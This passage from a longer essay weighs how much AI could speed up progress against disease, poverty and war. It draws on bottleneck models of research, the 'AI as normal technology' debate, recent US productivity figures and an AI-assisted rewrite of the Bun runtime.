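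According to Yudkowsky, the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Researchers can definitely test a drug, but the result takes years, whereas a program can reject a faulty proof almost at once. Quick results can also help an AI system learn from its mistakes much faster.

Amodei argues that intelligence can shorten trials by producing better drugs, since most trials are large because the drugs barely work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs roughly

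*n* = 16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

patients in each group, where *δ* is the average improvement and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary anyway. Suppose that survival times vary with a standard deviation of 12 months. A drug that adds three months then needs 256 patients in each group, while one that adds a year needs only 16.

But 16 patients are too few to detect rare side effects. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand. The Covid vaccines show that a good product can speed up testing and approval, but only to a point. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators then approved the first mRNA vaccines in nine months, which was very fast, though Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Even at two months, testing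 and approval would have taken far longer than design.

### Disease

Of the three evils that Hawking and colleagues hoped to end, disease is the one that most clearly persists for lack of intelligence. Nobody knows how to prevent Alzheimer's or cure most advanced cancers. Amodei points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If this continued for a century, they would fall to about 13% of today's level, so human researchers might eventually overcome most cancer without AI. He thinks AI could help cut both cases and deaths by 95% or more, and much sooner.

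Many people also die of diseases that doctors know how to prevent. A measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, yet measles still kills around 100,000 people a year, mostly unvaccinated young children. Vaccination programmes fall short for lack of clinics, money, peace and parents' trust. Intelligence can reduce some of these obstacles by making prevention easier to deliver. People can catch malaria repeatedly and need treatment each time, so a vaccine that worked after one dose would greatly simplify the task. Scientists might also alter mosquitoes so that they could not carry the disease. But mosquitoes cross borders, so releasing them in one country would affect neighbours that had not agreed to it.

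Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Smallpox is an encouraging precedent, but health workers eliminated it only in the 1970s, almost two centuries after the vaccine's invention.

### Poverty

Average income is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Engineers already know how to supply clean water and electricity, so a lack of knowledge about how to live well does not explain the gap. Part of it comes from a shortage of skilled people, which AI could relieve, as Russell hopes. Another part comes from how people share what they have. The world already produces more than ten times as much per person as the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

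Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease because economies are complicated and depend on what people will accept. His main reason for optimism is that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after officials made a few good decisions, such as concentrating on exports. He suggests that AI advisers could do as well or better. But other governments could read about those decisions and often failed to repeat them, perhaps because they could not carry them out or because powerful people stood to lose. An official who takes bribes for road contracts usually knows what he is doing, and even if AI exposed him, someone with power over him would still have to remove him.

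Technology sometimes lets people bypass bad government. Mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa because people could buy them without waiting for a state telephone company to lay cables. Cheap solar panels or an AI doctor on a phone might spread the same way.

Amodei's "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Ignoring population growth, the region's income per person would rise from $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would come close to China's level of about $13,000 only at the end of his range. Reaching the present American level would take 20 years at that rate, or 38 years at 10%.

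### War

War is the hardest of the three to blame on a lack of intelligence. But the political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. Suppose that two countries dispute territory worth 100, that country A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that a war would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 would leave both better off than a war.

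Overconfidence is one reason they may fight anyway. If each country thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 65 from fighting, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. AI could prevent such a war by making their estimates more accurate. But each side also gains from exaggerating its strength, which AI could help it do, and neither has much reason to trust the other's machines.

Two countries may also fight because neither can rely on the other's promises. A country that expects its rival to become unbeatable in five years may attack now, since the rival could break any agreement later. AI could make this problem worse by quickly changing the balance of power. Amodei recommends that democracies use AI to gain a clear military lead and offer to share its benefits with countries that support them. The offer might win over some countries, but a rival that expected to fall behind could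 strike before the lead became decisive.

Some rulers start wars because war keeps them in power while other people die, and they may be pursuing their aims intelligently. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace as he expects it to favour health, because it can help both sides in a conflict. In his 2016 speech, quoted by the University of Cambridge, Hawking named disease and poverty as the evils to eradicate and listed powerful autonomous weapons among the dangers of AI.

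## How much each increase in intelligence adds to progress

Most projects run into several limits at once. A team developing a drug needs ideas, equipment, cells that take days to grow and patients willing to join a trial. If the team became twice as clever and nothing else changed, it would probably finish sooner, but not in half the time.

In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same. Amodei gave the example of an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposed applying the term to intelligence, where it means the extra progress from a further increase in intelligence. He expected this return to fall as machines improved, and therefore thought that AI's ability to build better AI would have a smaller effect than people might imagine.

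The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model for calculating this return. He describes research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks, or bottlenecks, hold back the rest. Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with a number he calls *θ* (theta).

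### Two kinds of average

Suppose a farmer has two fields that each yield 60 sacks of wheat. If one field improves to 180 sacks, the average yield rises to 120. This arithmetic average has no bottleneck, because it keeps rising as long as one field improves, even if the other stays at 60.

Speeds on a journey average differently. Suppose a driver covers two 60-kilometre stretches of road at 60 kilometres an hour. If a new motorway lets her drive the first stretch at 180, her average speed for the whole journey rises to only 90. Even if the first stretch took no time, the average would be 120, because the second would still take an hour. Her average speed is the harmonic average of the speeds on the two stretches, and the slow stretch is a bottleneck.

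Both are cases of a general formula, which for two numbers *x* and *y* is

((*x*^*θ* + *y*^*θ*) / 2)^(1/*θ*)

When *θ* is 1, this gives the arithmetic average, which for 60 and 180 is 120. As *θ* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric average (for two numbers, the square root of their product), which is about 104. When *θ* is −1, the result is the harmonic average, 90. As *θ* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smaller number, 60. The lower *θ* is, the more the slowest part determines the result.

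In Jones's model, the rate of progress is proportional to an average of this kind, taken over the rates at which a team completes its tasks. He assumes that *θ* is below zero, so a single essential task that nobody could do would stop progress.

### Better machines at the same tasks

In the main example, Jones sets *θ* at −1 and assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines, which include everything from computers to microscopes. This assumption is based on the United States and other rich countries, where about two-thirds of research spending goes on people.

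Suppose a laboratory spends £4 million a year on machines and £8 million on people. If it has divided its budget as well as possible, the formula implies that a project's time divides in the same proportion, so a one-year project spends four months on machine tasks and eight on human ones. If the machines became infinitely good at their tasks, the four months would disappear, and so would the cost of the machines. The laboratory could then spend all £12 million on the human tasks and do them 1.5 times as fast, in five and a third months instead of eight. The whole project would be 2.25 times as fast, which is the most that better machines could achieve.

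Most of that gain comes from the earlier improvements. Machines twice as good would make progress 1.23 times as fast, machines ten times as good 1.68 times, and machines a hundred times as good 2.04 times. For a very small improvement, the marginal return equals the machines' share of spending, so machines that are 1% better speed up progress by about a third of 1%.

AI cannot do everything that research machines do, because much of the spending goes on things like buildings, telescopes and centrifuges. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, the laboratory saves two months and £2 million. Spending that money on the remaining work cuts it from ten months to eight and a third, so progress is only 1.44 times as fast.

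Even these figures are generous in one respect. Jones assumes that spending twice as much on a task gets it done twice as fast. That may be true of reading X-rays, but not of waiting for the results of a long trial.

### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

The results are very different if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Suppose it becomes infinitely good at all the machine tasks and a quarter of the human ones. The laboratory is left with six months of work, on which it used to spend £6 million. It can now spend £12 million, so the work takes three months, and progress is four times as fast. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, 24 days of work remain. Spending the £12 million on that work cuts it to less than two days, and progress is 225 times as fast.

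In general, let *h* be the share of the original spending that went on tasks AI still cannot do. With unlimited ability at everything else, the greatest possible speed-up is

(1/*h*)^(1 − 1/*θ*)

The table below applies this formula to several values of *θ*, again with a third of spending going to machines at the start. The last column gives the share of human tasks that AI must take over before a tenfold speed-up becomes possible.

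| *θ* | AI takes over no human tasks | AI takes over 25% | AI takes over 90% | Needed for tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | 3.4 times | 8 times | 3,375 times | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 4 times | 225 times | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 58 times | 68% |
| Minus infinity | 1.5 times | 2 times | 15 times | 85% |

Jones treats a tenfold speed-up as the mark of transformative AI, because the industrial revolution made economic growth about 10 to 20 times faster. When *θ* is −1, AI has to take over about half of human research tasks to reach that speed-up, however brilliant it is. The more tasks it takes over, the less brilliant it needs to be. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, machines must become about a hundred times as productive as they are now, but if it takes over 80%, ten times is enough.

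Automating more tasks would not speed up progress much on its own, though. Suppose machines took over every task people still do, but their advantage over people at those tasks was only as large as at the tasks they already do. If machines do half of all research tasks today, as Jones assumes in this example, progress would again be only 2.25 times as fast.

Amodei's guess that AI could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold is compatible with this model. He imagined AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", rather than a tool for analysing data. It would design experiments and run them by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people. With robots, AI would do almost all the work, but if people carried out the experiments, much of the work would still be human and the speed-up could be far smaller.

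The share of tasks that AI can take over varies by field. In pure mathematics almost every task is thinking, so Jones's model allows enormous acceleration there, and the run of AI proofs in 2026 fits the model. He expects much less acceleration in drug development and particle physics, which rely heavily on experiments. The share also varies by stage of a project. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, described AI as a strong aid to design, as with the protein-folding program AlphaFold, and a subtler aid in coming up with questions.

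### Evidence about the strength of bottlenecks

Computing offers a test because machines have already improved enormously at calculation, an important research task. Benjamin Jones remarked that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' progress in understanding the economy has not sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026) explained in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. He also noted that desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times as productive.

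This is strong evidence against an arithmetic average but weaker evidence for a harmonic one. If calculation had a weight of 2% in a geometric average, making it 100 million times as fast would increase the total by only about 45%. Computing could therefore have had modest effects so far even if *θ* were close to zero, and at zero there is no ceiling.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, uses a geometric average, with a weight of 70% on thinking and 30% on physical inputs. If thinking increases a hundredfold and physical inputs stay the same, total research input rises 25-fold. With a harmonic average and the same weights, it would rise only 3.3-fold. The 70% is labour's share of research spending, and Benjamin Jones used almost the same figure. Optimists and sceptics can therefore agree about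 how research budgets divide and still disagree greatly about what AI would do, because they use different kinds of average.

The best direct estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They examined teams of scientists and inventors in hundreds of fields and estimated *θ* by finding which kind of average of the members' individual records best predicted the team's success. *θ* appeared to be below zero in every field and was about −1 in the median field, which means that a weak member held a team back more than a strong one helped it.

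However, Ahmadpoor and Jones measured only differences between people. The best scientist on a team may be many times as successful as the weakest, but machines might be a million times as fast as people at some tasks. The result also describes how colleagues' abilities combine, and a machine's abilities may combine differently with those of the people who use it. The result makes −1 a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't justify treating the 2.25 or the 225 as a forecast.

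### Ideas that are getting harder to find

Benjamin Jones's figures apply to the moment when AI improves. Later effects depend on whether progress makes further progress easier or harder, and the evidence suggests that further progress usually becomes harder.

Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided economic growth into two factors:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

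Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers had risen steeply in many industries while research productivity had fallen. The density of transistors on chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 version of their paper, research productivity was falling by about 7% a year for chips and about 5% for crop yields, with a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

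Whether this means that ideas are getting harder to find depends on how one counts them. Bloom and colleagues count each fixed percentage improvement in a technology as one idea. A commentary on their paper, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, called it odd to take exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings of chip density, the next doubling adds over 30 million times as much density as the first did. There are 18 times as many researchers, so each adds nearly two million times as much density as a researcher did in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues conceded that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title in some ways.

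For the argument about AI, percentages are probably the better measure, since people notice when a computer becomes twice as fast but rarely notice how many transistors its chip has gained. On that measure, a single large increase in research effort would produce a burst of progress that gradually faded. Suppose effort increased tenfold and then stayed constant, while each step of progress kept reducing research productivity by as much as it has since the 1930s. Growth would be ten times as fast at first and would return to its old rate after about 18 years. In that time, people would make progress that would otherwise have taken 45 years.

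Those 27 extra years of progress would be worth a great deal. Falling research productivity is also a reason to want AI researchers. When productivity falls by 5% a year, the number of researchers has to double about every 14 years just to keep growth steady, and the human population cannot supply them forever. But AI would have to keep improving or multiplying for progress to stay faster than before.

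### When physical work is also needed

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), by an AI researcher and an economist, models production in general in a similar way. It divides the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. Physical things such as an arm or an excavator's shovel act on the world, and intelligence directs them. Better direction reduces waste until the shovel is working at its physical limit, and after that more intelligence adds nothing. Surgery and classroom teaching take a lot of thought but count as physical because somebody has to be in the room.

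Kording and Marinescu combined the intelligence and physical sectors with the same kind of average as Benjamin Jones, but with an exponent of about −0.67 instead of −1. If the sectors had equal weight and physical output stayed the same, doubling intelligence would raise total output by 36%. An eightfold increase would double output, and a thousandfold increase would raise it to about 2.8 times its original level, which is very close to the limit. Kording and Marinescu call this levelling off "intelligence saturation". Their simulations give the physical sector a weight of a fifth, which raises the limit to about 11 times the original output.

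In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over intelligence tasks, because people move into physical work and compete with each other there. This simulation holds the amount of AI and physical equipment constant. When the amount of AI doubles every six months instead, wages rise and then level off.

Kording and Marinescu borrowed their figure for how well intelligence can substitute for physical work from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with equipment, rather than measuring it directly. They reasoned that equipment is more like the physical sector and labour more like the intelligence sector. The figure matters more than most because returns to intelligence would never level off if the exponent were above zero. Kording and Marinescu hoped that people who disagree about AI's effects would argue about numbers like this instead.

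They also cite evidence that very high intelligence brings people limited rewards. Among the top 3% of earners in one study, cognitive ability declined slightly as pay rose. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following children with IQs above 140, many of whom did reasonably well without becoming famous. He had tested two future Nobel laureates and turned them away because their scores were too low. But pay is a poor measure of what someone contributes to progress, and the test may simply have failed to measure what made the rejected laureates good scientists.

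### Whether the bottlenecks will last

All of these ceilings depend on some task or input staying as it is. The most direct reply is that AI may take over the bottleneck tasks. Better telescopes and faster arithmetic each improved only one task, but the range of tasks AI can do is growing. This reply is consistent with a low *θ*. When *θ* is −1, halving the work left to people quadruples the greatest possible speed-up, so if AI goes from doing 90% of human tasks to 95%, the limit rises from 225 times to 900.

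Tadepalli's model of AI research, described earlier, works this way, because each improvement in AI also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could also be a bottleneck.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that machines' productivity on individual tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They concluded that the main benefit of automation has come from moving tasks to machines that keep improving quickly. This supports the emphasis on breadth, but there is still disagreement about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, objected that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has automation happening too late. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists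 and AI optimists talk past each other*, thought that such disagreements about growth come largely from how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

New tools can also create new human tasks. The economist Bronwyn Hall, discussing Benjamin Jones's paper, pointed out that computers have transformed parts of particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work. With AI, one new task is checking what it has produced. If a laboratory has to check a thousand promising molecules a week instead of ten, its staff may be as busy as before.

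Robots could relieve a shortage of physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid progress in technology would lead to an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained increase in the rate at which industry expands. Fixed delays of a few years would postpone this but not prevent it. Kording and Marinescu accept that robots might one day replace people in physical work on a large scale. Their model would still apply then, but it would separate tasks that machines do from tasks that people do.

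They doubt that robots will improve as quickly as AI, however. By their figures, the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in the thirty years to 2025. The price of having AI do a given task has recently halved about every six months, and at that rate it falls by the same proportion in 14 months. But if AI designed the robots and ran the factories that built them, the price of robots might fall much faster than it has.

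The economist Pascual Restrepo had argued that machines will eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replied that physical tasks might take much longer to automate than cognitive ones, because movement and handling objects, which people find easy, may need far more computing power than reasoning does. In Bara's example, a physical task needs ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive task after about 12 years and the physical task after about 92. Bara chose these numbers for illustration, and the delay depends heavily on them. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues thought it might for a while, the 80-year gap would shrink to seven years.

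Bottlenecks may also weaken over time. When one step becomes very cheap, researchers have a reason to reorganise their work around it. A chemist with almost free simulations, for instance, might make only the compounds that look best on a computer. If researchers adapt in this way, *θ* would be lower in the first year of a new technology than after twenty, and estimates based on how teams work today would be too pessimistic about the long run.

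### Measurements that would decide the matter

Benjamin Jones suggested measuring all three parts of his model separately for each field. To find the share of tasks that AI can do, researchers would have to list the field's tasks and compare the cost of a good result from AI with the cost from a person. He gave the example of PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 individually graded tasks, and the best system at the time succeeded at 21% of the work. Today's models would presumably do much better, but few other fields have a comparable list.

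Most tests of AI report the percentage of answers that are right, which is an arithmetic average. This suits an exam, where one mistake loses one mark, but it would be misleading for rocket design, where one mistake can destroy the rocket. If a project needs ten tasks to go right and AI gets each one right 90% of the time, all ten will succeed only 35% of the time. Jones therefore wants tests to weight failures by how much damage they would do in that field.

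*θ* is harder to measure because researchers would have to change one input while holding the others fixed. They could, for example, give randomly chosen laboratories unlimited AI help with one stage of their work and see how much sooner those laboratories finished. If a large improvement at one stage hardly changed the finishing date, bottlenecks would be strong.

For AI research, the existing data support opposite conclusions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how far researchers' thinking can replace computing power. In its main model the two are good substitutes, so AI could speed up its own development without many more computers. A second model accounts for the growing amount of computing power that frontier experiments need. In that model the two can hardly replace each other, as in the bottom row of the table. The paper proposes randomised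 trials to find out which model is right. Cunningham and colleagues also list training data and the computing power for training new AI models among the possible bottlenecks, so such trials would need to vary more than one input.

The share of work that only people can do is probably the most informative of these quantities to track, since much of the disagreement is about whether it will keep falling. Researchers would have to measure it every year in the same laboratories and count any new tasks that AI had created, such as checking its results. If the hours people spend on each discovery kept halving, even strong bottlenecks would not prevent a large acceleration. If those hours levelled off while AI kept improving, the marginal return to intelligence would be falling much as Kording and Marinescu expect.

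## The case that AI is a normal technology

Even after a laboratory makes a discovery, someone has to turn it into a product, and other people have to learn to use it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that these later steps will determine how soon AI changes society, however quickly AI itself improves.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and it expects AI's effects to be profound. It argues against the idea that AI will soon be like a separate species, acting on its own and perhaps beyond human control. The paper describes today's AI as a normal technology and recommends treating it as a tool that people can keep under control. It also predicts that AI's economic and social effects will take decades, as electricity's did.

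### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that arguments about superintelligence confuse capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. A program might diagnose skin cancer better than any doctor, but it has no power to treat anyone unless a clinic lets it order tests and prescribe drugs.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people became powerful mainly through knowledge and tools. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Like the cultural account of human success, this argument challenges the first premise only if "human intelligence" means what individual brains can do. The paper's distinction between capability and power is a stronger objection to the assumption that a sufficiently clever machine would automatically be powerful.

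The view that AI is a normal technology also bears on the second premise, that machines can greatly expand the intelligence available. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, so they expect good human teams to keep up with AI at forecasting. Chess is one of the few exceptions they allow, because a person can hardly improve on the program's moves. Their view is compatible with the second premise, since people with AI would have far more intelligence to call on, but it contradicts the stronger claim that machines will leave people behind.

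Comparing AI with people who use it is informative only while those people contribute something. A chess player who copies every move from a program is as strong as the program but adds nothing to it. In mathematics, Alpöge contributed a great deal to the Riemann proof, but for most of OpenAI's October results people did little more than pose the problem. If more work comes to resemble the October results, people using AI will still do as well as AI alone, but they will add little to it.

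### Why adoption is slower than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against the third premise, that lack of intelligence is a main limit on what people can achieve. They argue that a technology has to pass through several stages before it affects most people, and that something different limits the speed of each. Most of the AI examples and limits in this table come from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference. The electrical examples are for comparison.

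| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The dynamo | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Application | A motor that can drive a factory's machines | A program that helps people write code | The product has to work reliably in real conditions |
| Early adoption | An owner replaces a steam engine with a motor | Individuals use it to make simple apps | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
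| Adaptation | Owners redesign factories around production lines | People routinely have software made just for them | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

A system can do well in tests but fail in use. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. That worked well on old records but did not help a doctor who had not yet noticed anything wrong. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor have since joined other researchers in proposing that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

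AI systems take longer to improve where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but developing them took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

Once a product works, its effect depends on how much people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. It estimated the gain in output per hour at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The calculation is roughly

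gain in output per hour = share of hours spent using AI × gain during those hours

Both ends of the estimate imply that AI raised output per hour by 25% while people were using it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise overall output per hour by 10%. Reaching that share over 20 years would add only about half a percentage point a year to growth, while reaching it in two years would add nearly five. The same technology would therefore look revolutionary in the growth statistics only if people adopted it quickly.

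Companies can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* against mistaking this for rapid adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. That figure and the 2024 estimate are both old by the standards of AI and date from a time when agents could rarely do a day's work unaided.

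Adaptation is usually the slowest stage. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Many owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was. The gains came when they rearranged their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and gave them more autonomy. Each industry had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

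Narayanan and Kapoor add that better thinking often speeds up a step that wasn't causing the delay, because earlier technologies have already made the easy steps fast. In a lawsuit, for example, AI may help both sides write longer arguments, which gives the judge more to read without helping either side. They also point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

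Radiology is their clearest example of a job that has lasted longer than predicted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan reports in his slides that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, but they don't base this on any skill at which radiologists are known to beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Another possible explanation is that cheaper scans led doctors to order more of them, which would keep radiologists busy only until hospitals trusted AI to read the scans alone.

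### The 2026 restatement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. They call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Calling AI "transformative" is only a small concession, since Narayanan and Kapoor had compared it to electricity from the start. They also use the word more loosely than Benjamin Jones, who reserves it for a roughly tenfold acceleration.

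Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to its effects. This position is the "missing quadrant" on a chart with one axis for how seriously people take each. Many heads of AI companies, they argue, take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and so resist useful changes such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

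In medicine, for example, they agree that clinical trials could delay the benefits of faster drug discovery. But they treat this as a starting point and ask whether simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. Amodei asks much the same questions. Kapoor and colleagues cite his prediction of a century's progress in a few years as an example of ignoring obstacles. This is unfair, because he discussed the obstacles at length and disagreed mainly about how quickly people could overcome them.

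The largest change is in the treatment of self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed in 2025. When Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expressed surprise at this, they replied that many limits on AI are external, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. A law against unlicensed medical practice, for instance, applies equally to a better model. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieved self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to measure progress towards self-improvement. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, and report that in their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

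### Replies

AI might be able to redesign a workplace around itself, which an electric motor could not do, because much of the work of adopting a technology is thinking. Someone has to study how an office works, connect the new system to the old ones, teach the staff and find out why the results are sometimes wrong. If adoption is slow because too few people can do this work, AI could speed up its own adoption.

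theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argued that the only fundamental disagreement left is over whether AI can come to do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. The blogger had heard no good reason why any task should stay out of reach, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train a model on the recordings. This is a serious challenge to the idea that people will always have new work to move into. But even if AI could do every task involved in running a hospital, the hospital would still need permission to let it. Patients, regulators and insurers might take years to give it. New companies built around AI could avoid reorganising old ones, though they too would need licences and customers.

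AI can act as well as advise. The distinction between capability and power is reassuring if people decide how much power to give a machine and can take it back. An agent with access to a company's bank account and computers already has some power, and a chain of approvals could slow it enough to cancel the benefit of using it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that checking every AI decision tends to leave the person approving decisions without scrutiny, or to lose out to a less safe arrangement. They preferred to restrict what a system can reach, monitor it and make its actions reversible, and they expected businesses to do so because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That incentive would weaken as AI became more reliable. They also left military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to let machines act quickly.

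AI also differs from electricity in that it can do research, including research on how to improve AI. Electricity only made human inventors more productive. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster invention doesn't speed up the later stages in the table. This reply works for a new drug, which needs trials however it was found, but it is weaker for anything that AI can both invent and put to use inside a computer.

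Some critics accept the slow timetable but reject the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that when machines took over from muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what they will do when machines take over from brains. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will increasingly specify what they want from AI and supervise it. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thought they were "probably closer to right than wrong" about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The blogger argued that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is right, since a change can take decades and still be enormous, as the change from hunting to farming was, but it does not challenge the prediction about speed.

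### Output per hour in the United States

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, and would double output per hour in about 33 years. Companies could buy highly capable AI throughout the year, so the figure is strong evidence that capable models are not enough to transform an economy within months.

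We can't tell from the 2.1% growth in output per hour whether AI had an effect. If growth would otherwise have been 1.2%, AI added 0.9 points, about the top of the 2024 estimate. If it would have been 2.1% anyway, AI added nothing. The figure also leaves out benefits that nobody pays for, such as a free answer to a medical question.

The figure also does not show why the effect was not larger. Companies may have been slow to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or the models may not have been reliable enough, in which case better models would solve the problem. A low figure now is also weak evidence about the long run. Electricity had disappointing effects on productivity for decades before it changed how factories worked.

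AI companies' revenue suggests that adoption is speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue is a better guide to adoption than the number of users, because heavy users usually pay more. But some customers may be paying for experiments that fail.

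Studies of individual workers could measure the benefit more directly, but they are becoming harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that it had probably underestimated how much AI helped a group of software developers. The study missed tasks on which AI was likely to help most, and probably some of the most active users.

### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a widely used program that runs software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its founder, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which catches certain memory errors before a program runs. A Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), gives the details. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. One agent wrote code, two looked for mistakes and another corrected them. Sumner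 estimated that the job would have taken three developers about a year.

This is some of the best evidence that AI can do the work of adoption. Organisations often keep outdated systems because replacing the software would take too long. Sumner wrote in Bun (2026), the company's own account, that until very recently choosing a programming language was "a one-way decision" for a project like his. If that is no longer true, one obstacle to modernising air traffic control is now much smaller. Engineers would still have to show that the new system was safe and switch airports over to it without stopping flights.

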